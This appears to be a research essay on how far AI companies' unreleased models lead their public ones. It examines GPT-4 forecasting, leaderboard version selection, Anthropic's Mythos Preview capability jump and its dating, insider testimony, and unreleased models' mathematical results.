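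Loss on OpenAI's own code means little to most people, so the company also tried to predict GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation, it predicted the results very accurately for one group and almost as accurately for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

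OpenAI found other capabilities harder to predict. Its example was a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which earlier models had done worse as they got larger, a trend that GPT-4 reversed. The company could therefore anticipate the overall size of the improvement and still be surprised by particular abilities. The public did not have the forecast, and it had no test results for the finished model until seven months after pretraining ended.

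A prediction like this can make a large step in capability less surprising inside OpenAI than outside, even if the company never builds a model halfway between the old one and the new one. But the prediction did not raise OpenAI's internal frontier, which rose only as the model itself improved.

GPT-4 is also some of the best evidence that smooth loss curves extend beyond small open models, since a single curve fitted models across four orders of magnitude of computation. The evidence on reinforcement learning is more limited. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a reasoning model from January 2025, used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, about as many as Khatri and colleagues' longest run, though on slower chips. Khatri and colleagues also note that OpenAI's reinforcement learning computation grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3. Smooth curves on maths problems are weak evidence of how a much larger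 model learns to complete software projects that take people days.

The skills Liu and colleagues studied are even further from the frontier. Their evidence that abilities arrive in a consistent order comes from models of at most 13 billion parameters and tasks a child could do. It is reasonable to expect frontier models to learn simple parts of a task before the whole, but the open checkpoints can't show whether frontier models learn the last part of a long task over a day or several months. The checkpoints do show that inferring a sudden change in the whole model from one benchmark would be misleading.

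### Choosing the best of many versions

Companies usually have several candidate versions of a model and must choose one to release. Testing many of them on a public leaderboard before choosing can make the released model look better than it is.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site calculates each model's score from these votes, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. The researchers combined data on about 2 million comparisons and 243 models, and collected a sample of live comparisons between January and March 2025 to identify unreleased models. They found that a few companies had tested many private versions and could publish only the result they preferred. Meta tested 27 in March alone, just before it released Llama 4, and another 16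 on the site's separate image leaderboard. Google had ten on the main leaderboard. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the same leaderboard.

The researchers could not see the private versions' scores, so they could not show that Meta had published the highest-scoring version or measure how much Meta had gained. In their own test, Cohere submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

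In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed the findings. It pointed out that the uncertainty ranges of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. It also said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and allowed any company to submit as many versions as the site had room for. Its sharpest criticism was that the benefit of private testing in one simulation depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures for that simulation, a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

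The effect can be calculated without the simulation. Suppose all the versions are equally good and each score contains independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The best of 27 scores will be about 2σ above the average. The scores of Cohere's identical copies had uncertainty ranges of about ±21 points. If those are 95% ranges, σ is about 11 points, which gives the following results.

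| Versions tested | Expected excess of the best score | In leaderboard points, if σ is 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 25 |

LMArena estimated a smaller gain of about 11 points from 50 versions with 3,000 votes, which would make σ about 5. More votes make each score more precise, so both estimates may be right for different numbers of votes. Both are far below 100 points, but a gain of 11 to 25 points could still move a model up several places, since four models scored within the 17-point gap between Cohere's identical copies.

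If the versions really differ in quality, the best score is higher still, and part of the gain is real. If their true quality varied by as much as the noise, the best of 27 would score about 31 points above the average, and about half of that would be real. LMArena has a fair point that it is useful for a leaderboard to find the best version. New votes after the release remove the luck. LMArena said that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

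Publishing only the best-scoring version creates an apparent jump only when a company chooses from more versions than before. If it always publishes the best of 27, every score is about 22 points too high, and the differences between releases stay the same. If it switches from testing one version to testing 27, the score rises by an extra 22 points once, at the next release. The same applies to benchmark results in a company's own launch announcement if it used those results to choose the version.

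The version of Llama 4 that Meta first entered on the LMArena leaderboard was not the one people could download. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this "Experimental" version was customised to please human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. A chart of released models that used the experimental version's score would have shown a capability that the public did not have.

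### Anonymous models before release

Developers privately test unreleased models on Chatbot Arena, a public website, where a visitor may get an answer from a code-named model weeks before its release. But one answer reveals little about a model's overall ability, and LMArena, which runs the site, publishes scores only for publicly available models.

An experimental version of Google's Gemini reached first place on the leaderboard on 14 November 2024. OpenAI's updated GPT-4o replaced it on 20 November, and another experimental Gemini took the lead back the next day. Singh and colleagues think it unlikely that Google could have developed, refined and tested a new model in a week, so it had probably been testing several versions at the same time. If so, Google chose which version to show and when, and the week between the two is almost no evidence of how fast its models were improving.

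## Testing one large jump, Claude Mythos Preview, against the release-timing explanation

Claude Mythos Preview is a good frontier model for testing the release-timing explanation because Anthropic published the date its staff began using it, the date the public learned of it, and an analysis of how far it departed from the company's trend. It appeared two months after Claude Opus 4.6, with a gain that would have taken about six months at Anthropic's earlier pace.

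### From internal use to general release

Anthropic released Opus 4.6, then its best model, on 5 February 2026. On 24 February it gave staff an early version of Mythos Preview. Before doing so, it spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's systems, because results during training had suggested it would be very capable. Anthropic had not done this with any earlier model. It announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, and published the model's test results. Outside the company, only a small group of partners got access, for defensive cybersecurity work.

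Anthropic restricted the model mainly because it could independently find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The company's policy on catastrophic risks did not require the restriction.

Ordinary customers first got a model of this class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, announced it as making "Mythos-level capabilities available to all customers". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. General access stopped on 12 June after a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's archive page for the *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*. Access had presumably resumed by July, when Anthropic described Fable 5 as its most capable general-access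 model.

Fable 5 was a newer model than Mythos Preview, not a delayed release of it. On Anthropic's index, the model underlying Fable 5 scored 161.3, while the best version of Mythos Preview scored 158.9.

### How Anthropic fitted the break

Anthropic built its index using Epoch AI's method and added its own data. The version in the Mythos Preview system card covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and benchmarks appear in both the internal and the public data, so the two are only weakly linked. Few benchmarks were hard enough for a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain.

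To measure the trend, Anthropic kept only the highest-scoring configuration of each of its own models and dropped any model that did not beat all earlier ones. It appears to date models by public release, which would put Mythos Preview at 7 April. It then fitted one straight line before a breakpoint and another after it, using each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn as the breakpoint. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one.

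*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post about the jump, gives the slopes behind those ratios. Progress speeds up from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6.

The early slopes are almost identical because they rest on years of models. The late slopes differ because so few models come after the break. When the break is at Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview is the only later model, and its score and date alone determine how steeply the new line rises. Suppose a model lands x points above a trend of g points a year, and the new line leaves the old one T years earlier. The new slope is then

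g + x/T.

If x is six points and g is 15.7, a line that starts two months before the model has a slope of about 52 points a year. A line that starts four and a half months before, roughly the time since Opus 4.5, has a slope of about 32, even though the model and its score are the same. The size of the excess is therefore more informative than the ratio of slopes.

Anthropic tested the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out. It still found an upward bend, but its size varied considerably with the data and method.

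*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reads scores of about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview off Anthropic's chart, a gain of eight points. At a slope of 67.4 points per year, the gain over the 61 days between them would be 11.3 points. The blogger may have misread the chart, as the post suggests, or Opus 4.6's actual score may not fall on the fitted line. An earlier date for Mythos Preview would also explain the difference, since a gain of eight points at that slope takes only 43 days.

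A figure that Anthropic published with Opus 4.7 supports the lower reading. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, fitted to Anthropic's best models up to Opus 4.6. The trend alone would have added 2.3 points in 61 days, so the total gain was about eight points.

### How far the lag would have had to fall

At 15.7 points a year, an eight-point gain takes 6.1 months. Mythos Preview came 2.0 months after Opus 4.6, so the apparent jump was equal to 4.1 extra months of progress. If progress inside Anthropic was steady, release timing alone could explain the jump only if Opus 4.6 waited 4.1 months longer between completion and release than Mythos Preview waited between completion and announcement.

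Staff received an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, and Anthropic kept training the model after that, so the final version was at most six weeks old when it was released on 7 April. For release timing to explain the jump, Opus 4.6 would therefore have had to be between 4.1 and 5.5 months old at its own release, so Anthropic would have had to finish it between late August and early October 2025.

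In late November 2025, however, Anthropic released Opus 4.5, the weaker predecessor of Opus 4.6. The timing explanation works only if the company had been holding a finished Opus 4.6 for at least seven weeks by then and launched Opus 4.5 anyway, which is hard to believe.

If Anthropic finished Opus 4.6 after releasing Opus 4.5, it released Opus 4.6 at most 2.4 months after finishing it. A shorter lag for Mythos Preview could then account for at most 2.4 of the jump's 4.1 months, and only if Anthropic announced the model on the day it was complete. Anthropic ran most of its published tests on the final version, which probably took some weeks. Allowing three weeks for testing lowers the maximum to 1.7 months. If the lag was the same for both models, it explains none of the jump.

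Measurement error could change the size of the jump more than any of these assumptions about dates. In June, Anthropic gave an uncertainty range of 156.2 to 162.8 for Mythos Preview's best version. That range spans about five months of progress, more than the jump itself. The true excess might be only a month or two, which a shorter lag could explain, or it might be well over six months.

### Changing one date but not the other

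Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview in February, and they presumably used Opus 4.6 before its release too, so a chart of internal use should move both models' points back. Moving only Mythos Preview's point, to 24 February, and leaving Opus 4.6 at its public release date makes the eight-point gain seem to have taken 19 days. The table assumes, purely for illustration, that staff also had Opus 4.6 for six weeks before its release.

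| Date for Opus 4.6 | Date for Mythos Preview | Days between | Apparent rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release, 5 February | Announcement, 7 April | 61 | 48 points a year |
| Release, 5 February | First internal use, 24 February | 19 | 154 points a year |
| Assumed first internal use, 25 December | Announcement, 7 April | 103 | 28 points a year |
| Assumed first internal use, 25 December | First internal use, 24 February | 61 | 48 points a year |

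Moving only Mythos Preview more than triples the apparent rate, while moving only Opus 4.6 cuts it by about 40%. Moving both by the same amount leaves the rate unchanged.

The second row also pairs a February date with the April model's score, even though Anthropic improved the model in between. For instance, some of its most effective training against reckless behaviour came after the early versions that staff used. A point at 24 February should show the score of that day's version, which was probably lower.

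Dating the jump by general release makes it later but only slightly smaller. Fable 5 came out 124 days after Opus 4.6, about twice the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but its underlying model was also 2.4 points better than Mythos Preview. The total gain of about ten points equals nearly eight months of progress on Anthropic's old trend, achieved in four months, so the excess is almost four months. Most customers saw the jump nine weeks after Anthropic announced it. They received Opus 4.8, which was on the old trend, on 28 May, and twelve days later they could use Fable 5, which was several points better.

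### METR's measurement

METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview before the April announcement and published the result on its time horizon page on 8 May. It estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

That result fits both ordinary progress and a jump. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. If horizons double every four months, two months of normal progress would give about 17 hours, and six months would give about 34. Both are well inside METR's interval, as is the 40 hours that Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated from Anthropic's index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* arrived at 87 hours by assuming a larger jump and a three-month doubling time. That is above the interval, but METR can't use its tasks to rule it out with any confidence. The longest task takes about 30 hours, according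 to Todd, and METR added a warning about results above 16 hours on the same day it published this one.

Todd suggested watching the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. This was about one hour for Opus 4.6, and Todd expected about six for Mythos Preview if the jump was real. Six hours is well within the range of METR's tasks, so this measure could distinguish the two possibilities much better.

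### What later models did to the break

Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which scored about one point above the old trend, a difference within the error. Opus 4.8 was also on the old trend. Neither changed the fitted break, because Anthropic's method includes only models that beat every earlier model. Their scores are only weak evidence that progress had slowed again, since neither was Anthropic's best model.

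The next models of the Mythos class provide a better test. Anthropic recalculates the whole index whenever it adds data, so a model's score can differ by a point or two between editions. Mythos 5, for example, scored 161.3 in June and 159.5 in September. The table therefore takes each gain from a single edition and compares it with the gain the fitted slopes would have predicted.

| Models | Days between | Actual gain | At 15.7 points a year | At 28.8 | At 67.4 |
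|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 | 63 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 11.6 |
| Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 | 84 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 6.6 | 15.5 |

Both gains are close to the old pace or slightly below it. The scores are too uncertain for either row alone to rule out a slope of 28.8 points a year, but that slope would have produced a gain of 11.6 points over the full five months, and the actual gain was 4.9. The slope of 67.4 points a year, which would have produced a gain of 27, was plainly an artefact of fitting a line to one new model.

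Anthropic also concluded in June that the frontier was following its old trend at a higher level. If Mythos Preview had started a compounding acceleration, Mythos 5 should have been further above the old trend line than Mythos Preview was, but the distance was about the same. Anthropic was a little less certain in July, after Opus 5 became the first Opus model above the old line and scored about as high as Mythos 5. It saw no further change in slope but called the picture inconclusive. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored near the raised line, and Anthropic described the jump as a one-time event.

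### Faster research through AI

The steady pace after April is the best evidence that AI models had not sped up Anthropic's research enough to cause the jump. If they had, the speed-up should have continued, and probably grown, once staff could use Mythos Preview.

The speedup would also have had to be very large, since Anthropic would have needed to work three times as fast to make six months of progress in two. In an informal survey, its technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall pace, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks the model really made staff about 1.6 times as productive, and Todd estimates that this would speed up progress by only about 20%.

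Mythos Preview also couldn't have done much to create itself, because the people who built it had to rely on earlier models. Anthropic interviewed them and attributed the identifiable gains to human research done without significant help from AI. It gave external reviewers more detail but kept the advance itself secret, so the public can't check this. Anthropic also had an interest in the answer, because its safety policy treats AI doubling the pace of progress as a dangerous threshold. The later scores therefore matter more than the interviews.

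### A larger model trained alongside Opus

The early version of Mythos Preview was ready 19 days after Opus 4.6 came out. Pretraining a frontier model takes months, so Anthropic must have done most of that work before it released Opus 4.6. The two months between the public dates therefore don't measure how long Mythos Preview took to develop.

The new model was probably much bigger. Todd infers that it was roughly five times the size because its price was about five times as high. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that it belonged to a new tier above Opus. The same post relays Greenblatt's guess that Anthropic used around 10²⁷ calculations to train it, and notes that this roughly matches the industry's long-run trend. The training run may have been a big step for Anthropic without being unusual for a leading company.

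A one-off increase in model size would explain much of what happened next. It would move the best models to a higher trend line without speeding up later progress, and smaller models released at the same time would stay on the old line, as Opus 4.7 and 4.8 did. Opus 5 caught up in July, which suggests Anthropic had found ways to get similar results from its Opus class. A research advance could produce the same pattern if it reached the Opus models a few months late. We can't tell from the scores whether the jump came from a larger model or a better method, and Anthropic may well have had both.

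A partly trained Mythos Preview may already have been better than Opus 4.6 on 5 February. If so, Anthropic released its second-best model that day, and part of April's jump was progress it had already made by then. The signs of strong ability during training make this plausible, but they show only that Anthropic expected a very capable model by 24 February, not when the model became better than Opus 4.6.

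### The choice of tests and the choice of company

Anthropic named benchmark selection as its greatest uncertainty, because a different reasonable set of tests could make Mythos Preview look more or less exceptional. On CyberGym, where models reproduce known software flaws, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview succeeded 83.1% of the time and Opus 4.8 78.8%. The gap was much larger when the models had to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into full working attacks, which Mythos Preview did in 70.8% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. An index that gives more weight to tests like the Firefox one will show a larger jump.

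The gap on the overall index was more stable. Mythos Preview led Opus 4.7 by about 4.5 points in Anthropic's April figures and by 4.2 in May, when Anthropic used only 11 evaluations to score Opus 4.8. The jump therefore remains when the tests change, although all of them come from the set Anthropic chose to track.

Anthropic's result is consistent with Todd's report that outsiders placed Mythos Preview on trend on Epoch AI's index. The model was well above Anthropic's trend but close to the industry's, because Anthropic had been behind. The outsiders had no independent test results. As a reader pointed out under Todd's article, they had converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale to compare Mythos Preview with models from OpenAI and Google.

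Their estimate was about 161, which Todd thought slightly too high. The best public model in early April was GPT-5.4 Pro, released 33 days earlier with a score of about 158. An immediate general release of Mythos Preview would have raised the record by about three points, compared with the 1.3 points expected from the industry's trend over those 33 days. This apparent jump of around six weeks is well within the measurement error, and is smaller than the four-month jump on Anthropic's chart.

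Even that small jump never appeared among generally available models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro later in April with a similar score, and Fable 5, released in June, raised Epoch AI's record by only 0.8 points. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics made a similar point about hacking, noting that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks. Because two companies reached a similar level within weeks of each other, a breakthrough that only Anthropic had is a less likely explanation, though OpenAI could have got there by a different route.

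Most likely, Anthropic trained a larger model with better methods and caught up with OpenAI, while a shorter lag added between zero and two months to the jump. Anthropic could narrow that range by publishing the dates of scores it already has. Its June report mentions several versions of Mythos Preview but gives only the highest score. If a version from January had already beaten Opus 4.6, the internal improvement took at least two months and began before Opus 4.6 was released to the public. If the 24 February version was still no better than Opus 4.6, the improvement took at most six weeks, and the jump was even steeper inside Anthropic than it appeared to the public.

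## What insiders and unreleased models' results say about the present gap

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the clearest statement of the release-timing explanation in March 2024, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether there would be more leaps like ChatGPT. Altman answered that to him "it all feels pretty continuous", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. When Fridman replied that outsiders did see leaps, Altman treated this as a fault in OpenAI's releases. He said the company had shown the public GPT-1, 2, 3 and 4, instead of working in secret until GPT-5, to avoid shocks. If people still felt them, he said, perhaps OpenAI should release "even more iteratively".

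By November 2026, however, people close to Anthropic and OpenAI were saying that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers and that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills (2026) reported this in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article that drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies.

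### What insiders' testimony is worth

Altman had a reason to call progress smooth, since OpenAI defends its staged releases by arguing that they avoid surprising the world. But he also told Fridman that the company was "somehow missing the mark". This admission reflected badly on OpenAI, which makes the rest of his answer easier to believe.

It is less clear what felt continuous to Altman. Later in the interview he recalled a saying of Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, that the company multiplies 200 medium-sized things together into one giant thing. An executive who follows those improvements one by one will see steady progress in research, even if the company's best model improves in steps, each time a new training run combines a batch of them. Altman's remark is decent evidence that OpenAI's leaders saw improvements coming, but weaker evidence that the company's best internal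 model improved smoothly.

He was also speaking before reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the clearest break in the data. In March he said that OpenAI had not "cracked the code yet" on better reasoning. If he meant it, much of o1's improvement came in the last six of the ten months that OpenAI kept the project secret.

Memory is another problem, because people who have long known how something turned out tend to forget that it surprised them, and ChatGPT was more than a year old by then. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research recalls that ChatGPT's success seemed to surprise even the people who had worked on it. DeepSeek's V3 model was also much better than most people, including employees of American AI companies, expected.

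Mills's sources had different motives, and some feared that executives would put profit before safety. Alarmed employees are more likely to talk to a journalist than colleagues who find the new models unremarkable, so two dozen sources can't show how widespread the shock was. The article also gives no capability scores for the breakthroughs, so researchers may have been shocked by what a model could do rather than by how quickly it had improved. Still, Mills quotes two company replies, and neither denies that the stronger models exist.

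Altman and the shocked researchers could both be right, even about the same model. Companies restrict information internally, so a researcher on another team may first see a new model on the day all staff get access. To that researcher, its capabilities appear all at once, as they later do to the public, while the chief executive has been hearing about the model for months.

Leaks also make a company's progress look more sudden than it was, because people leak dramatic developments more often than small improvements from one week's checkpoint to the next. Altman complained to Fridman that leaks plagued OpenAI, then declined to discuss Q*, the leaked project behind o1.

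### An estimate of 2.5 months

Buck has estimated how useful insider knowledge would be to him. He compared working at a frontier company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with the private information that normally comes with the job, to knowing now everything he would know n months in the future. His median guess was that the two would be equally useful for making AI go well if n were 2.5.

He reached it by judgement, after considering three kinds of private knowledge. He thought the most valuable was how companies train their models to behave and how they deal with safety problems, followed by early knowledge of model capabilities and then technical secrets. Company staff he informally polled gave a similar median, but he wished someone would do a proper survey.

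The 2.5-month figure measures something broader than internal lag. Some of an employee's extra knowledge, such as how trustworthy particular colleagues are, has little to do with capability. Buck also hears a lot of industry gossip, so a job would teach him less than it would teach most outsiders. A crystal ball would show him every company's future releases, but a job would mostly show him one company's, so it might have to reveal that company's work much more than 2.5 months ahead to be worth as much.

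Buck doubted that staff learned much sooner than outsiders when it came to capabilities alone. His essay discusses Mythos Preview, from April 2026, but none of the mathematical results that unreleased models produced from August onwards, probably because it was written before them. Those results are a reason to think that the staff's advantage has grown.

### What unreleased models have done in mathematics

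On 10 August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described an attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 predicts where a certain function equals zero, and it bears on how prime numbers are distributed. An unreleased Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it raised the share of zeros proven to lie where predicted from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a full proof. By late November, a mathematician at the company had presented a proof of the hypothesis made with an unreleased research version of Claude. It is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026).

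OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced the company's main result, a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. The proof settled a question that had been open for about 90 years. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*, reports that roughly 10,000 agents (copies of the model working on their own) ran in parallel. They finished on 5 September, after about 88 hours.

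OpenAI said it had started the effort partly because of rumours about other people's results and partly because of a "step change" in its internal model's performance (quoted in Willison, 2026). This contradicts the idea that progress always feels continuous inside OpenAI. The company wrote this within days of the event, so faulty memory is not a concern, but it was announcing a success and had good reason to make its model sound new.

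The same model soon produced many more results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, from 6 October, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, so it is hard to attribute the model's success entirely to enormous computing budgets. OpenAI added that it was still working to release the model.

| Result from an unreleased model | Announced | Public model known to match it | Time |
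|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI | July 2025 | DeepSeek's, late November 2025 | about 4 months |
| Improved bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic | 10 August 2026 | none | nearly 4 months so far |
| Navier–Stokes, OpenAI | 8 September 2026 | none | nearly 3 months so far |
| Large set of further results, OpenAI | 6 October 2026 | none | 2 months so far |
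| Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic | November 2026 | none | a few weeks so far |

The finding of "none" is weaker than it looks. Once a company publishes a proof, the problem is no longer a fair test of later models, which may have seen the answer. A public model would have to solve a different problem of similar difficulty, and there are few of those.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that it came out on 17 November and scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* concentrates on office work, coding, computer use and cost. Mills's sources were still describing much stronger unreleased models a week after the release, so the model behind the proofs probably remains private.

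A chart that OpenAI published in September allows a more direct comparison with a public model. On selected open problems in mathematics, the internal model's best result was nearly 48%, almost three times GPT-6 Astra's best, according to *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026) by Yicai, a Chinese business news service. An ordinary benchmark would have hidden the difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for that model on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, which leaves a better model almost no room to score higher.

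The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index can roughly convert the rise from 16% to 48% on the open problems into a lead in index points. If success on these problems rises with capability as steeply as on ARC-AGI, the internal model was about 8 points ahead, or six months of progress at 15.5 points a year. If it rises as gently as on WeirdML, the lead was about 19 points, or 15 months. Nobody has measured how steeply success rises on the open problems, so the calculation mostly shows how much the estimated lead can vary for the same two scores.

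Public models were also closer to the Navier–Stokes result than the announcement alone suggests. Willison reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works for Anthropic, had worked on the problem for almost a year. They used Claude and OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol heavily, and had a breakthrough on 15 August, three weeks before OpenAI's agents finished. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on drafts the pair had entered into its coding tool. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but he says it did not answer his question about training. If the model did learn from those drafts, its success is weaker evidence of a large lead over public models.

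### Why a famous proof is weak evidence of general ability

Enough time has passed since the 2025 Olympiad to see how long public models took to match OpenAI's result. Its unreleased model reached gold-medal level in July, and in August AI Frontiers cited this as a sign that companies were hiding systems considerably ahead of public ones. On 28 November, Yicai reported on a new public model from DeepSeek, calling it the first of gold-medal standard. Another public model may have reached that standard earlier without being tested, so the gap for this one skill was at most four months.

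Public progress stayed ordinary in the half year after OpenAI's unreleased model achieved a gold result in mathematics. On Epoch AI's index, the public record rose by about 6.7 points between o3-pro in June 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro in December, or about 13 points a year, somewhat slower than the usual 15.5. If the gold had reflected a large general lead, the record should have jumped when that lead reached the market.

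When models make many attempts at a problem, a modest difference in reliability can also produce a large difference in results. Suppose 10,000 agents work independently, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of proving a theorem. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If each agent is a third as likely to succeed, that chance falls to 28%. The company with the better model may well announce a historic proof while the other announces nothing, even though either model would almost certainly fail on a single try. Real agents share ideas and mistakes, so the actual numbers will differ.

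This works in mathematics because a computer can pick out the one correct proof. It fails for most office work, where somebody would have to read 10,000 reports. Mathematics also suits reinforcement learning unusually well. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier, but on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, it scored 72.6%, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone judging its general ability by its mathematics would have expected a much larger gain on OSWorld 2.0.

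Companies also choose which successes to publish. In 2000, a foundation offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven questions, the Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI tried its internal model on all of those still open and on a few other famous problems, but the public remembers the one it solved. OpenAI's October release is better evidence because it included figures on how many problems the model had attempted.

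Selective reporting can also hide ability. A company that found its model unusually good at AI research would have a commercial reason to keep quiet, while publishing a theorem would reveal little to competitors. Mills's sources mention rapid advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research. Because these reports cover several fields, they support the case for a large general gap better than any single proof does, but the sources gave no measurements.

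### Is the lag growing or shrinking?

Buck expected competition to shorten the lag in the near term. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues the opposite in his 2 December essay *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026). He argues that release will hurt the leading companies more and benefit them less, and he wants a rule tying internal use to public release.

Preparing a model for public launch is mostly dull work. The company has to build filters against misuse, design interfaces, set up secure versions with cloud partners, and consult lawyers. It also has to train the model to make slides and animated videos, which its own researchers don't need. A company that hopes its models will soon design better ones would rather spend that effort on research. Patel thinks reaching superintelligence first would be worth far more than some extra sales now. He also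 thinks new releases may become more unpopular as models start to replace office workers, so companies may fear a government crackdown if they keep releasing models.

Researchers were already leaning towards this view in 2025. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere that August and September. Twenty of them clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, for instance that it would depend on the company.

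The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of all 25 expecting companies to increasingly reserve advanced coding or research systems for internal use. The figure may be higher because a gradual move towards secrecy is easier to predict than outright withholding.

In 12 of the interviews, people argued that releasing such a model would help competitors. In ten, they pointed to the shortage of chips, since a company can't use the same chip to serve customers and run experiments at the same time. One participant guessed that $100,000 of computing might do $1 million worth of a researcher's work. The most common argument for release, also made in ten interviews, was that companies need the money. A startup founder said that secrecy is less likely than people think, because the companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and must show investors growing revenue.

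The sample limits what we can conclude from these proportions. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 accepted. They recruited some based on published work on self-improving AI and others through personal contacts, and used Claude to sort the answers into categories. The participants were also predicting what companies would do with future models, so their answers don't measure the gap in 2025.

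Patel and the founder disagree because they differ on how much a leading company still needs its customers' money. A company might avoid choosing between revenue and holding back its best model by selling a weaker one. One interviewee expected companies to do this, using their best model to train cheaper ones for the public. Revenue would then keep growing while the hidden gap widened.

Safety work doesn't always lengthen the lag. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security. A delay at that stage postpones the model and its release equally, so the lag stays the same. OpenAI's new safety requirements, which its spokesperson said could slow releases, would lengthen the lag unless they also slowed training.

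Recent cases support Patel's view. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after its staff began using it, and the public has waited at least three months for OpenAI's mathematical model. These are only two cases, and both drew attention because the models were exceptional. Buck expects longer lags later, once a company is far ahead of its rivals, but that probably doesn't explain these delays, since Anthropic and OpenAI are still close competitors. According to Mills's sources, the companies are holding models back because they have struggled to make them safe enough.

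### The same lag hides more when progress is faster

Patel points out that the capability gap can widen even if the lag stays the same. If the time horizon doubles every d months and the lag is L months, the best internal model's horizon is 2^(L/d) times that of a model released today.

| Doubling time | 1-month lag | 3-month lag | 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.1× | 1.3× | 1.8× |
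| 4 months | 1.2× | 1.7× | 2.8× |
| 2 months | 1.4× | 2.8× | 8× |

The long-run pace since 2019 was close to the first row's, and the recent pace is close to the second's. If AI models sped up research enough to reach the third row's pace, a company would have to cut a six-month lag to three months to keep the gap the same as in the second row.

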